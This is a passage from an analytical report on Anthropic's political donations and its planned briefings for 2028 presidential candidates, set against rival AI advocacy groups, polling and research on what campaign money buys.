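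This was the company's own money, and more than twice what AnthroPAC had raised from employees in six months. Of the $900,000, $750,000 went to Democratic committees and none to Republican ones. Robin Swanson, a spokeswoman for the state party, said the gifts would "help us elect Democrats up and down the ballot" and help defeat Proposition 39, a measure that Trump supported. Federal law doesn't let a party use company money to support candidates for Congress, so the party has to spend Anthropic's gifts on state and local races, the ballot measure and other permitted work.

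There may be practical reasons for the choice. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, Democrats have large majorities in California's legislature, and the state's AI laws affect the company more than those of most other states. A company that only wanted access to the people in power there would give mainly to Democrats. Other technology companies gave much more. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026), from the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, reports that spending on California's legislative races had passed $128 million by late October, and that at least 20% of contributions to outside groups came from technology interests.

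Still, the gifts are hard to reconcile with the even-handed image that Anthropic has built in Washington. Its July promise covered only its money for Public First Action, so paying for party activity in California did not break it. But someone who had read in July that the company's $40 million could not be used to influence any election might not have expected it to fund a party's election work three months later. The lead will have to explain to Republican presidential campaigns why Anthropic made these gifts. That would be easier if the company could point to a similar gift to a Republican state party, but no such gift appears to have been reported.

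### Amodei, Brown and the rest of the staff

Employees have given $5.29 million in their own names to AI-related political groups and candidates, by Transformer's count. Most of it, $3.15 million, went to the Public First super PAC, including Amodei's $1 million. Peter Lofgren, an engineer, gave $999,900. Jan Leike, who leads research on keeping AI models under human control, gave $400,000. The Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* put the contributions from employees other than Amodei at $2.15 million, which matches the filings.

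Whether or not anyone planned it, Anthropic pays for the network's educational work, while its chief executive and some of his colleagues pay for election ads. The company is not allowed to reimburse them, and there is no evidence that it has. But when Amodei gives $1 million to a super PAC that supports the same policies as his company, few candidates will treat the gift as purely private.

Employees had also made 302 donations directly to campaigns, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, which implies only about 70 donors. OpenAI's employees gave about $300,000 in the same period. Campaigns like direct donations because they can spend them on whatever they need, while a super PAC has to guess what would help.

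The main recipients were Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, Democratic congressional candidates who had led the efforts to pass AI safety laws in New York and California. By the latest count, Bores had received $263,000, Wiener $202,199, and Manny Rutinel, a Democrat in Colorado, $191,863. Another employee, Daniel Ziegler, created a super PAC to support Bores. This is apparently Dream NYC, which received $790,000 in staff money, all of it from Ziegler. These sums are substantial for a single House primary but small next to the $3.2 billion that, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), outside groups spent on this year's decided general-election races.

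An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that employees donate "as private citizens" and decide for themselves how to take part in politics. Their donations look more like the choices of people who care about AI policy than of people following a company plan. Leike, for example, gave $7,000 each to Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, who were rivals for the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan, and $100,000 each to a Republican and a Democratic super PAC in the Public First network.

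State donations appear in other records. Beale (2026) reported that Anthropic employees donated over $64,000 to Massachusetts state campaigns while lawmakers there considered new AI safety rules.

Tom Brown, the co-founder who deals with the Trump administration, is moving toward the Republicans. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found three early donations from him, all to Democrats: $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a Virginia candidate in 2021, and $2,900 to Carrick Flynn, an Oregon candidate supported by effective altruists, in 2022. In April 2026 his wife, Michelle Valentine, began making the maximum legal donations to Republicans. Shultz found no earlier federal donations from her. He calls Brown a new donor to Republican causes and considers the change conveniently timed, since Anthropic was then trying to repair its relations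 with the White House. The Wall Street Journal, which he quotes, reported that the couple privately describe themselves as allies of the Republican Party. Their change of politics could be sincere even if the timing was convenient.

### How bipartisan the money is

The answer depends heavily on which money is counted. The table uses federal filings for gifts by AnthroPAC and staff, and sorts super PACs by the candidates they support.

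| Channel | Whose money | Amount | Partisan balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnthroPAC to candidates | Employees' | $198,250 | 52% to Republicans, 48% to Democrats |
| AnthroPAC to national party committees | Employees' | $60,000 | Even |
| Public First Action | The company's | $40 million | A bipartisan group, with a ban on election use |
| California committees and turnout | The company's | $900,000 | 83% to Democratic committees, the rest to a turnout group |
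| Public First super PAC | Amodei's and other employees' | $3.15 million | Part of a network that supports both parties |
| Super PACs that support one party's candidates | Employees' | $995,000 | 89% Democratic, 11% Republican |
| AI-related candidates, directly | Employees' | $780,162 | All to Democrats |

Anthropic's claim to be bipartisan holds up well for AnthroPAC. Reports on the second quarter of 2026 put its gifts at 55% to Republicans and 45% to Democrats, and later filings brought the split closer to even. Public First Action also has bipartisan leadership and alliances. The claim fails for the company's gifts in California. It doesn't really apply to employees, who never promised to be bipartisan, but a Republican candidate may reasonably take their donations as a sign of what people at the company think.

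Percentages are most likely to mislead when they describe staff giving. In the second-quarter reports, 68.8% of this money went to Democrats and 12.9% to Republicans, which leaves 18.3% for groups that belong to neither party. Amodei and his colleagues gave $3.15 million to Public First in that quarter. For that to fit within 18.3%, total staff giving would have to be more than $17 million, over three times what the tracker shows. The percentages probably leave out the Public First money or count it as giving to a party.

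In the tracker, by contrast, about 32% of the $5.29 million went to Democratic candidates and the super PACs that support them, 2% to a Republican super PAC, and 66% to Public First and AnthroPAC, which work with both parties. Excluding those two groups, the Democratic share is 94%. The tracker includes only recipients connected with AI policy, so it could miss donations to other Republicans or Democrats. Even so, every count shows that when Anthropic's employees choose a party, they mostly choose the Democrats.

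Some critics put the Democratic share at 99.8%, a figure that includes donations by an early investor and a board member. AnthroPAC's $104,000 for Republican candidates shows that this can't describe the company's own staff. If that sum were only 0.2% of the total, the total would be $52 million, about ten times what the tracker attributes to employees. The figure must either leave out AnthroPAC or consist almost entirely of money from a few very rich people who don't work at Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's headline total of $174 million from Anthropic's "backers" to Democrats suggests that such donors can give far more than the staff, although it may cover different years.

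Questions about a board member's politics are fair because directors oversee the company. There is less reason to include an early investor, who may have bought shares years before Anthropic had any political program and, as an outside shareholder, has little say in how the company is run. A Republican campaign that wants evidence of partisanship would do better to ask about the $750,000 for California's Democrats, which Anthropic chose to give from its own funds.

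## The 2028 field and the other groups advising it on AI

As of early December 2026, reporters still described all the leading contenders for president as potential candidates. Stokel-Walker (2026) picked out eight of them in *Where the candidates stand on AI*. The Republicans are Vice President JD Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Florida Governor Ron DeSantis. The Democrats are California Governor Gavin Newsom, former Vice President Kamala Harris, former Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia. Many more Democrats may run.

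No contender or news outlet appears to have mentioned a briefing from Anthropic. The closest known link between the company and a possible candidate is Brad Carson, the former Oklahoma congressman who co-founded Public First Action. McHugh reports in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* that Carson, a Democrat, is likely to run, though he had not made a final decision by mid-November. Donors in the AI safety movement have been urging him to run. One person familiar with his plans called it a "keyhole shot", which seems fair because he left Congress in 2005 and his political network spent millions on Republicans this year.

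If Carson runs, Anthropic will find its promise of "equal terms" much harder to defend, because it would be offering his rivals a briefing after giving $40 million to the group he leads. It could still treat every campaign the same way, but the other Democrats would have good reason to doubt that it was doing so.

### Vance, DeSantis and the Republican line

Vance opposes heavy regulation partly because he distrusts companies like Anthropic. He thinks strict rules would help China and would let the biggest AI companies shut out smaller competitors. When Amodei and other executives asked for more government oversight in September, Vance said the request felt like a "Trojan horse". Stokel-Walker points out that Vance's position has hardly changed since February 2025, when he warned European leaders in Paris against burdensome rules. In the same speech, Vance promised that American workers would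 benefit from AI.

A briefing for Vance would therefore have to start with the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic can reply that its framework exempts small developers, but that may not satisfy someone who also worries about how much power large developers have.

ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported that DeSantis is the most prominent Republican to have distanced himself from Trump's support for the AI industry, and that he is widely believed to be preparing another presidential run. He may be more open to Anthropic's case for safeguards than Vance is, but a candidate who criticizes the industry has little to gain from being photographed with an AI chief executive.

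The Republican position could still shift before the primaries. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, worries that Vance might become the first major candidate after Ocasio-Cortez to support a moratorium on AI data centers. In *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Axios, 2026), he said this would be "a huge miss" for the Democrats.

### Democrats and the question of a pause

For that article in August, Axios asked nearly 20 potential Democratic candidates whether they agreed with Senator Bernie Sanders that AI companies should stop building machines people cannot control. Only Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, answered directly. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he said. About half did not reply, including Harris, Newsom and Buttigieg.

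On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May, resigned and accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Within a day, at least 22 elected leaders responded with calls for regulation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). They included Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, Senators Mark Kelly, Chris Murphy and Chris Van Hollen, and Representative Ro Khanna of California. So several of the people Anthropic hopes to brief took up the issue this fall because one of its own employees had denounced the company. Amodei's essay and Trump's dismissal of the danger followed within a week.

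Colvin's *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) describes the speeches and orders that came next. NBC Palm Springs' *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026) extends the list to December. The table combines the three accounts.

| Democrat | Main positions on AI |
|---|---|
| Newsom | Independent oversight of AI companies under state law, with California's rules as a minimum for federal ones |
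| Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro | Federal standards; slowing advanced systems, if necessary, until their safety can be established |
| Buttigieg | Federal regulation like that of aviation or nuclear energy, and a "kill switch" for rogue AI |
| Ossoff | Inspectors in the leading laboratories, new legislation and an international treaty |
| Kelly | A tax on leading AI companies to pay for training and larger unemployment benefits |
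| Arizona Senator Ruben Gallego | Public service jobs for displaced workers, paid for by taxes on the technology industry |
| Maryland Governor Wes Moore | Protection for workers, children and people's likenesses; human control of autonomous systems |
| Khanna | A federal AI agency, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models |
| Ocasio-Cortez | Strict safety standards, public oversight and a moratorium on data centers |

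Most of these Democrats now agree that the federal government should regulate AI, but they differ on how far it should go. Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez have gone furthest by co-sponsoring the Sanders and Casar bill for a ban on superintelligence and a pause. In August, Ocasio-Cortez's office had declined to comment on halting the technology, and Khanna had avoided the question. Shapiro's position is closer to Amodei's because Shapiro would accept a slowdown but isn't asking for a ban.

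Newsom, Buttigieg and Ossoff want things that Anthropic has already proposed in some form, such as outside inspection, so the company would mostly be supplying detail. It would have a harder time with Kelly and Gallego. They want AI companies to pay for the jobs they eliminate, and Anthropic's proposals for workers leave open who would pay.

Some Democrats distrust AI companies. After a trip to Silicon Valley, Murphy wrote that talk of ethical AI is "just whitewash". Ocasio-Cortez told supporters that technology oligarchs are a bigger threat to humanity than robots. Both may see little difference between a company that presents itself as the responsible one and its rivals. Most voters also see little difference, according to Politico polling that McHugh cites. More Americans think Amodei is a Republican than think he is a Democrat.

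### Why candidates want advice now

The contenders have about six months to prepare for the first Democratic debates. Some will have to take a position much sooner, because Democrats take control of Congress in January and plan to work on AI legislation. Senators such as Kelly, Gallego and Murphy may then have to vote on it. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explains that some skeptical Republicans may help, but that Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry.

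The AI issues that candidates must address also keep changing. In the first week of December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about advanced chips smuggled into China, and Gallego and Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia used the hearing to attack the industry. A candidate who had prepared only for questions about jobs would have had nothing to say about smuggling. Newsom and DeSantis will also lose the state agencies that now advise them when they leave office in January.

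Some contenders have consulted other politicians, including Casar; Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist; and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. These advisers have an advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI because they don't sell AI, although they have their own policies to promote.

### The midterm result and the polls

On November 3, Democrats won control of Congress, and voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures that limited data centers, including a ban in Ohio. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in The Conversation, argues that the two results are connected. In August, the researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults and found that 65% opposed data centers in their own communities, including 52% of Republicans. Of the opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat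 in their House race and 25% for the Republican.

The link between opposing data centers and voting Democratic remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. That makes their argument plausible but doesn't prove it. Trump promoted data centers loudly, and some people who had already turned against him may have come to oppose data centers for that reason.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The question combines two subjects, so someone worried about noise from a nearby data center would give the same answer as someone worried about human extinction. Stokel-Walker cites a narrower Reuters/Ipsos question, in which 42% of registered voters rated limits on building AI data centers as very important or as their top issue.

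More people will call a subject important when a pollster asks about it directly than will choose it over the economy or health care. Navigator, a Democratic-aligned polling project, found that the share of people naming AI as a priority had risen from 7% to 21%, which still left about four in five who did not name it. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) concluded shortly before the midterms that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 race, though he grants that most Americans would probably find this absurd. The trend so far supports his forecast but does not establish it.

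The best recent evidence of what people want from the government on AI is a September survey of US adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, which Labow (2026) also emphasizes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Slightly less than half gave the same importance to competing with China, the subject of one of Anthropic's four main policy papers.

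Campaigns will also see several figures from people with something to promote. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, published by the Rainey Center, a policy organization, reports that 81% of voters said it was essential or important for the 2028 candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Voters have little reason to tell a pollster that a plan to protect jobs is unimportant, so the figure is weak evidence of what kind of plan they want.

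The Democratic group Tomorrow Together commissioned surveys in four swing House districts. Voters there trusted Democrats more than Republicans, by 7 to 10 points, to hold AI executives accountable (Curi, 2026, *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*). But in the national AP-NORC survey, few people thought either party had an advantage on AI. The surveys covered different places and asked different questions. The word "accountable" favors Democrats, and a Republican pollster could probably get the opposite result by asking which party would keep America ahead of China.

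### OpenAI's memo and essay

OpenAI reached the candidates first. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent a memo to about six possible candidates, and Politico published it in full on November 2, the day before the election. Two days later OpenAI posted his essay, *Special Edition: 2028 – The AI Election* (2026).

Lehane compares 2028 to 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt offered a new social contract to people who felt powerless. He wants candidates to find a "third path" between those who would let AI advance without speed limits and "a self-appointed elite" that would keep control of it. He doesn't say who the elite are, but readers in the industry will probably think of Anthropic and the AI safety movement.

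Lehane then poses five questions for candidates, on safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and the race with China. In his answer on safety, he says firmly that AI is a machine without a soul or feelings, and adds that 81% of voters say it couldn't have a soul. Anthropic's framework covers what a dangerous model might do and who should test it, so a candidate could agree with Lehane about souls and still accept all of the framework.

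The memo is most forceful on data centers. Lehane imagines an early Democratic event where the candidates have to raise their hands if they support a moratorium, and the United States losing its lead to China six months later for lack of computing power. He wrote that the show of hands could become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote" to invade Iraq (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*). He also wants people to call data centers "compute campuses".

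Lehane's comparison with the Iraq vote is shrewd, because that vote damaged several Democrats who later ran for president. But the sequence he imagines is a guess, and it comes from OpenAI, which needs an enormous amount of computing power. Lehane also reports that OpenAI's analysts found likely Chinese influence operations spreading claims that AI construction raises electricity bills. Even if the analysts are right, the complaint can be justified, and Anthropic's pledge on electricity costs suggests that at least one AI company takes it seriously.

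Lehane's polling could also easily mislead a candidate who read only the headline numbers. He says 66% of voters support continued AI development and 24% favor a pause. But the 66% combines 53% of voters who also want stronger safeguards and oversight with 13% who want development to continue without them. In total, 77% want either more safeguards or a pause.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want federal rules and now talk about speed limits, but they approach candidates differently. Lehane gives political advice, much of it for Democrats, including figures on ads and a warning about a debate stage. Anthropic says it will educate "every serious candidate" in both parties. Lehane's memo is probably more useful to a campaign manager this winter, and because it is public, opponents can check it and object. Anthropic hasn't published anything comparable for candidates, so it is harder to say whether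 its briefings will be better.

### Public First Action and its rivals

The other groups have more money for elections than either company's policy staff, and they can threaten candidates as well as inform them.

Public First Action has written a memo on its goals for 2027 and 2028. It wants federal AI laws that leave states free to make their own, and it plans to support candidates who favor safeguards and oppose campaigns funded by the technology industry. It intends to work on races from the presidency down to state legislatures, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech* ("Anthropic is preparing a political campaign against Big Tech"), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The headline attributes the campaign to Anthropic, although the group is legally separate from the company.

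Its plan differs on preemption from Anthropic's, which would accept some federal override of state rules. A candidate who heard from both might reasonably ask which position Anthropic's $40 million supports.

Although Carson is a Democrat, Public First Action announced a $15 million project in July to win Republicans and conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. With Vance in the lead and DeSantis dissenting, that money may matter more in the Republican primary than in the Democratic one, where most of the field already agrees on safeguards.

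Leading the Future argues for a single national framework that would encourage innovation. It works through Think Big, which supports Democrats, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI. The nonprofit has sent candidates a questionnaire on AI policy, and Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* suggests it may use the answers to score them, as the cryptocurrency industry did. A questionnaire is an inexpensive and effective way to get promises from candidates, because they have to answer in writing and know that the people reading their answers have a super PAC.

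Trump's allies wanted a more reliable partner than Leading the Future, which also supports Democrats. In March they announced Innovation Council Action, with a claimed $100 million. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported finding no spending in public records. The group is a 501(c)(4) organization and doesn't have to disclose much, so it may still appear in the Republican primary.

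Tomorrow Together works only with Democrats. It spent $6.5 million on the midterms and in November began a research project on how to talk to voters about AI, starting with $1.1 million. Its co-founder Rob Flaherty believes Trump has given the Democrats the lead on the issue. The group may be the most direct competitor to Anthropic's briefings, because it can tell a Democratic campaign what to say and how voters are likely to react.

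In October, the progressive group Guardrails Action sent politicians a letter saying they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). On the same day, the super PAC Guardrails Alliance began a campaign against candidates of both parties who had AI industry support, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026).

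| Adviser | Message to candidates | Method | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test the most powerful models and pace their development | Private briefings, planned | Company funds; no published budget |
| OpenAI | Offer a "third path" and avoid a data center moratorium | Memo, then a public essay | Company funds |
| Public First Action | Pass federal safeguards without overriding the states | Issue campaigns, with affiliated super PACs | About $80 million raised, half from Anthropic |
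| Leading the Future | Adopt one national framework that favors innovation | Super PACs and a candidate questionnaire | About $125 million, mainly from investors and Greg Brockman |
| Tomorrow Together | Make regulation a Democratic issue | Ads, polling and research on messages | $6.5 million spent on the midterms |
| Guardrails Alliance | Reject the AI industry's support | Ads against candidates the industry backs | More than $1 million in each of at least two races |

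The figure for Public First Action comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The $125 million for Leading the Future covers its whole network. Its main committee had received about $76 million by October 14, and $47 million of the $52 million it had paid out went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Adding those transfers to the affiliates' own spending would count the same money twice.

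The Democratic debate pledge will limit these groups less than its wording suggests, because it covers ads for or against a candidate in the primary but not ads that deal only with AI policy. Public First Action or Build American AI could spend heavily on such ads in South Carolina without any candidate having to denounce them.

### What the money achieved in 2026

AI companies and their backers gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes donations from both Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders, although the two camps often opposed each other.

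The networks around Leading the Future and Public First fought mostly in primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one race, Bores' campaign for a House seat in New York. Think Big alone spent more than $8 million against him. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs". AI money also supported him, so the result doesn't show how much the attacks mattered, but Leading the Future could tell other politicians that its first major target had lost.

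The networks then became cautious, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future supported dozens of winners, but most of them would have won anyway. The candidates on whom it took larger risks lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. American Mission spent over $2 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who received 46.5% of the vote, and more than $500,000 each on two Republican House candidates, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. All three lost. In September, Brockman had also backed out of giving the network another $25 million.

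Guardrails Alliance was more successful. It spent more than $1 million each against Flint and Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, and both lost. Its ads don't deserve all the credit, at least for Flint's defeat, because Flint was a Republican running in a year when Democrats won almost every close race.

The wider figures show how much the national mood mattered. In the general election, 44% of all outside money in decided races was on the winning side, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026). The share was 3% for the largest Republican Senate super PAC and 100% for its Democratic counterpart. Differences in their consultants' skill are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, but donors also tend to give to candidates who are already ahead.

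Leading the Future originally aimed to make politicians afraid to regulate AI, but it did badly with the Democrats who may run for president. Bores lost his primary in June, yet by the end of September most of the likely field had called for new rules. Bores has also kept some influence, since presidential contenders have asked him what those rules should be.

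## Earlier company programs for campaigns, and the evidence on what access buys

Technology companies have run organized programs for presidential candidates before, most visibly in the 2008 and 2016 elections, so Bruce Freed's remark that he had not seen a company engage with campaigns so formally is only partly right. Freed also seems to have pictured something more formal than Anthropic has announced. He spoke to Forlini of engagement "through a presidential election engagement committee", but Anthropic has only advertised for one person to build a program.

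### Google's candidate visits

In 2007 Google invited all the presidential candidates to its California headquarters to answer employees' questions. Two Google executives, McLaughlin and Schrage (2007), reported in *Presidential campaign trail winds through the Googleplex* that Hillary Clinton came in February and John McCain in May, and that Google posted complete, unedited videos of both talks. Seven candidates had visited by the start of December, according to a Taipei Times column by Randall Stross (2007). Google's own list adds Chris Dodd, who visited later that month.

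Writing for Google in *McCain talks tech policy at Googleplex*, Kovacevich (2007) said openly that the company was interested in the visits and wanted to hear the candidates' views on issues affecting its business. He sorted McCain's answers under four of Google's policy priorities: internet access, immigration, competitiveness and trade. McCain told the staff that he believed in less regulation and that Google needed to hire the best people from all over the world.

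The candidates sat on a stage without a lectern for 45 to 60 minutes and could not choose the questions. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, jokingly asked McCain how to sort a million numbers in a small amount of computer memory. Barack Obama got the same question six months later and delighted the audience with an answer his staff had prepared. Obama was the only one of the seven to announce technology policy details during his visit. But technology bloggers already considered him and John Edwards the strongest candidates on internet issues, so the visit probably did more to publicize his views than to form them.

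Anthropic's promise to approach every serious candidate in both parties therefore has a precedent from nearly 20 years ago. Google went further in one respect, because anyone could watch its executives' questions and what the candidates said. Ron Paul's session had more than 350,000 views by December 2007. The candidates did most of the talking at Google, while Anthropic's staff will presumably do much of it themselves.

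### The companies' staff in the 2016 campaigns

By 2016 the companies were doing far more than hosting talks. In *Technology Firms Shape Political Communication*, Kreiss and McGregor studied how Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter worked with that year's campaigns. They interviewed company staff and the campaigns' digital directors, and observed the Democratic convention. The study used 14 in-depth interviews, according to *Hashtag Politics*, a 2017 article in the University of North Carolina's *Endeavors*. This evidence is enough to describe how the arrangement worked, but not to measure its effect on votes or policy.

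Kreiss and McGregor found that the companies organized their political teams by party and hired people with Republican or Democratic backgrounds to serve campaigns from their own party. Facebook, Google and Twitter staff advised campaigns on strategy, content and which voters to target, much as paid digital consultants would. Rand Paul's team, for example, went to Google's headquarters for "ideation" sessions, and Google came up with the idea of livestreaming a day of his campaign on YouTube.

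The companies wanted advertising revenue, publicity, and good relations with people who might later regulate them. In a BuzzFeed News article about their research, *Forget Russian Trolls. Facebook's Own Staff Helped Win The Election*, Kreiss and McGregor described the help as a form of subsidy to the campaigns that also served the companies' long-term lobbying. Katie Harbath, who sees Anthropic's program as the start of a relationship with the next White House, did similar work at the time as Facebook's director of global politics and government outreach. She told Kreiss that much of the work there consisted of answering campaigns' questions.

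Google and Facebook offered their staff to every presidential campaign, according to *Partisan Programming* (2018), a critical report by the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability. Donald Trump's team had few digital staff and insisted that the companies send people to its San Antonio office. Clinton's campaign had more than 200 digital staff and turned down similar offers, according to VICE News' *Trump campaign had help from 8 Silicon Valley staffers*. So although every campaign got the offer, the one that most needed help received the most. The same could happen with Anthropic's program in 2027, when a candidate with one overworked policy aide will have more use for a briefing than a governor with a large staff.

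Campaign for Accountability also found an early example at Google of the problem Anthropic faces in giving one person several political roles. Google's team lead for US politics wrote on his LinkedIn profile that he sold ads to campaigns while helping the company's lobbyists influence officials. Another Google employee had moved from lobbying the White House to running international elections outreach. The group worried that nothing stopped information from passing between Google's election work and its lobbying, though it did not show that any had.

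Facebook's defense was that it gave campaigns the same sales support it gave commercial customers. Anthropic can't say that about policy briefings, because they don't help a campaign use a product it has bought. But a briefing helps a campaign much less than a Facebook employee who works in its office and improves its ads every day.

Two parts of Anthropic's plan do seem new. The company plans to teach candidates about policy as a program in its own right, and to continue through the platform, the convention and the transition. Google's visits were single events, and the 2016 teams were attached to an advertising business. Having the same person help run a PAC is also unusual compared with these two precedents. The rest of the plan, including the bipartisan invitation and the wish to know a future president early, is familiar.

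The earlier programs don't appear to have given the companies lasting protection. In October 2020 the Justice Department sued Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly, and in December the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook on similar grounds. Both suits came under Trump, whose 2016 campaign the companies had helped a great deal. On the other side, Campaign for Accountability points out that Greg Abbott, as Texas attorney general, dropped an antitrust investigation of Google during his 2014 campaign for governor, but it concedes that no evidence connects this to Google's role in campaigns.

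### Donors and meetings

Anecdotes like these can't settle whether access or money changes what politicians do. A company may give to a senator because she already agrees with it, and she may meet its lobbyists for the same reason, so the gift and the meeting would go together even if neither caused the other. Conversely, if companies give mainly to legislators whose support is in doubt, the gifts could win votes and still appear useless, because those legislators would vote with the company less often than its reliable supporters do.

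*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) avoided this problem with an experiment. In summer 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal political organization, was asking members of Congress to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. In each of 191 House districts, it found about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to meet with their representative's office. All 191 representatives belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill.

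Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar records and districts, and chose one office in each group at random. The organization then emailed every office to request a meeting. Emails to the chosen offices described the visitors as "local campaign donors", and emails to the others described them as "local constituents". The emails differed only in a few words of this kind. They didn't name the visitors or say that anyone had given to that particular representative.

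| Most senior person offered | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" hardly changed the chance of getting a meeting, but it greatly raised the rank of the person who came. If the label had made no difference, gaps as large as those in the second and third rows would have arisen by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker for the representatives themselves, where a gap as large as the one found would have arisen 7% of the time.

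The percentages are based on small numbers. Only 3 of the 127 offices in the "constituents" group made the representative or chief of staff available, compared with 8 of the 64 in the "donors" group. The direction of the effect is convincing, but "five times as likely" would be too precise.

The experiment also could not show whether the meetings worked, because only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study. They came in equal shares from the two groups, and some had never replied to the emails. Nor does the experiment establish why the offices responded as they did. Some may have hoped for donations, and others may have assumed that donors knew more about policy or cared more about the issue.

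The detail most relevant to Anthropic is that staff in the offices responded to a hint about what kind of people were asking, even though nobody promised or mentioned a future gift. A presidential campaign can learn far more than that about Anthropic from public records, so it will still think about money even if nobody brings it up. Anthropic also has less need of the hint, because a company worth $1 trillion can probably get a meeting with most campaigns whether or not AnthroPAC gives them anything.

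### What companies gain when their candidates win

If politicians repaid corporate donors with valuable favors, a company's shares should rise when a candidate it funded won. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested this using nearly 150,000 corporate PAC contributions in 18,744 races for Congress, governor and state legislatures between 1980 and 2010.

Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) reports that a narrow win for a company's candidate raised the company's share price by 0.05% on average, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The study focused on races that ended within 5% of a tie, where luck largely decided who won, because large, successful companies are better at picking winners and would have skewed a simple comparison between companies that backed winners and companies that backed losers.

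Very close races might not be typical, and the most powerful legislators rarely face one. So the researchers also looked at 119 Senate races that had an online betting market. When a candidate's chances improved during the campaign, the share prices of companies that had given to that candidate did not noticeably respond.

The range of uncertainty in the Cato Institute's *Quid Pro Quo* rules out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value for each additional winner it had funded. At the offer price, 0.3% of Anthropic's value would be about $3.3 billion. The average covers thousands of companies, most of them much smaller, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic could gain anything like this much. But a result close to zero in percentage terms still leaves room for favors that most people would call large.

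*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013), an earlier draft paper, found much bigger effects in close special elections to Congress, which fill seats that become vacant between regular elections. The gap between companies that had backed winners and those that had backed losers was 1.7% to 6.8% of their value. Few other political events move share prices on the day of a special election, which makes the effect easier to isolate. But special elections are rare, so a few odd cases can change the average a lot, and the larger study is the better guide to what companies usually get.

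Fowler and his colleagues add that even a gain near the top of their range would not justify a personal gift to the company's PAC, because the donor would receive so little of it. The roughly 50 Anthropic employees who gave AnthroPAC the $5,000 maximum are therefore unlikely to have done so to raise the value of their shares, and conviction or loyalty to the company is a better explanation.

An important limit of the study for the presidential program is that it measured contributions but not lobbying, on which companies spend far more. Spenkuch warned against concluding that companies have no influence in politics.

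### Lobbying as help for allies

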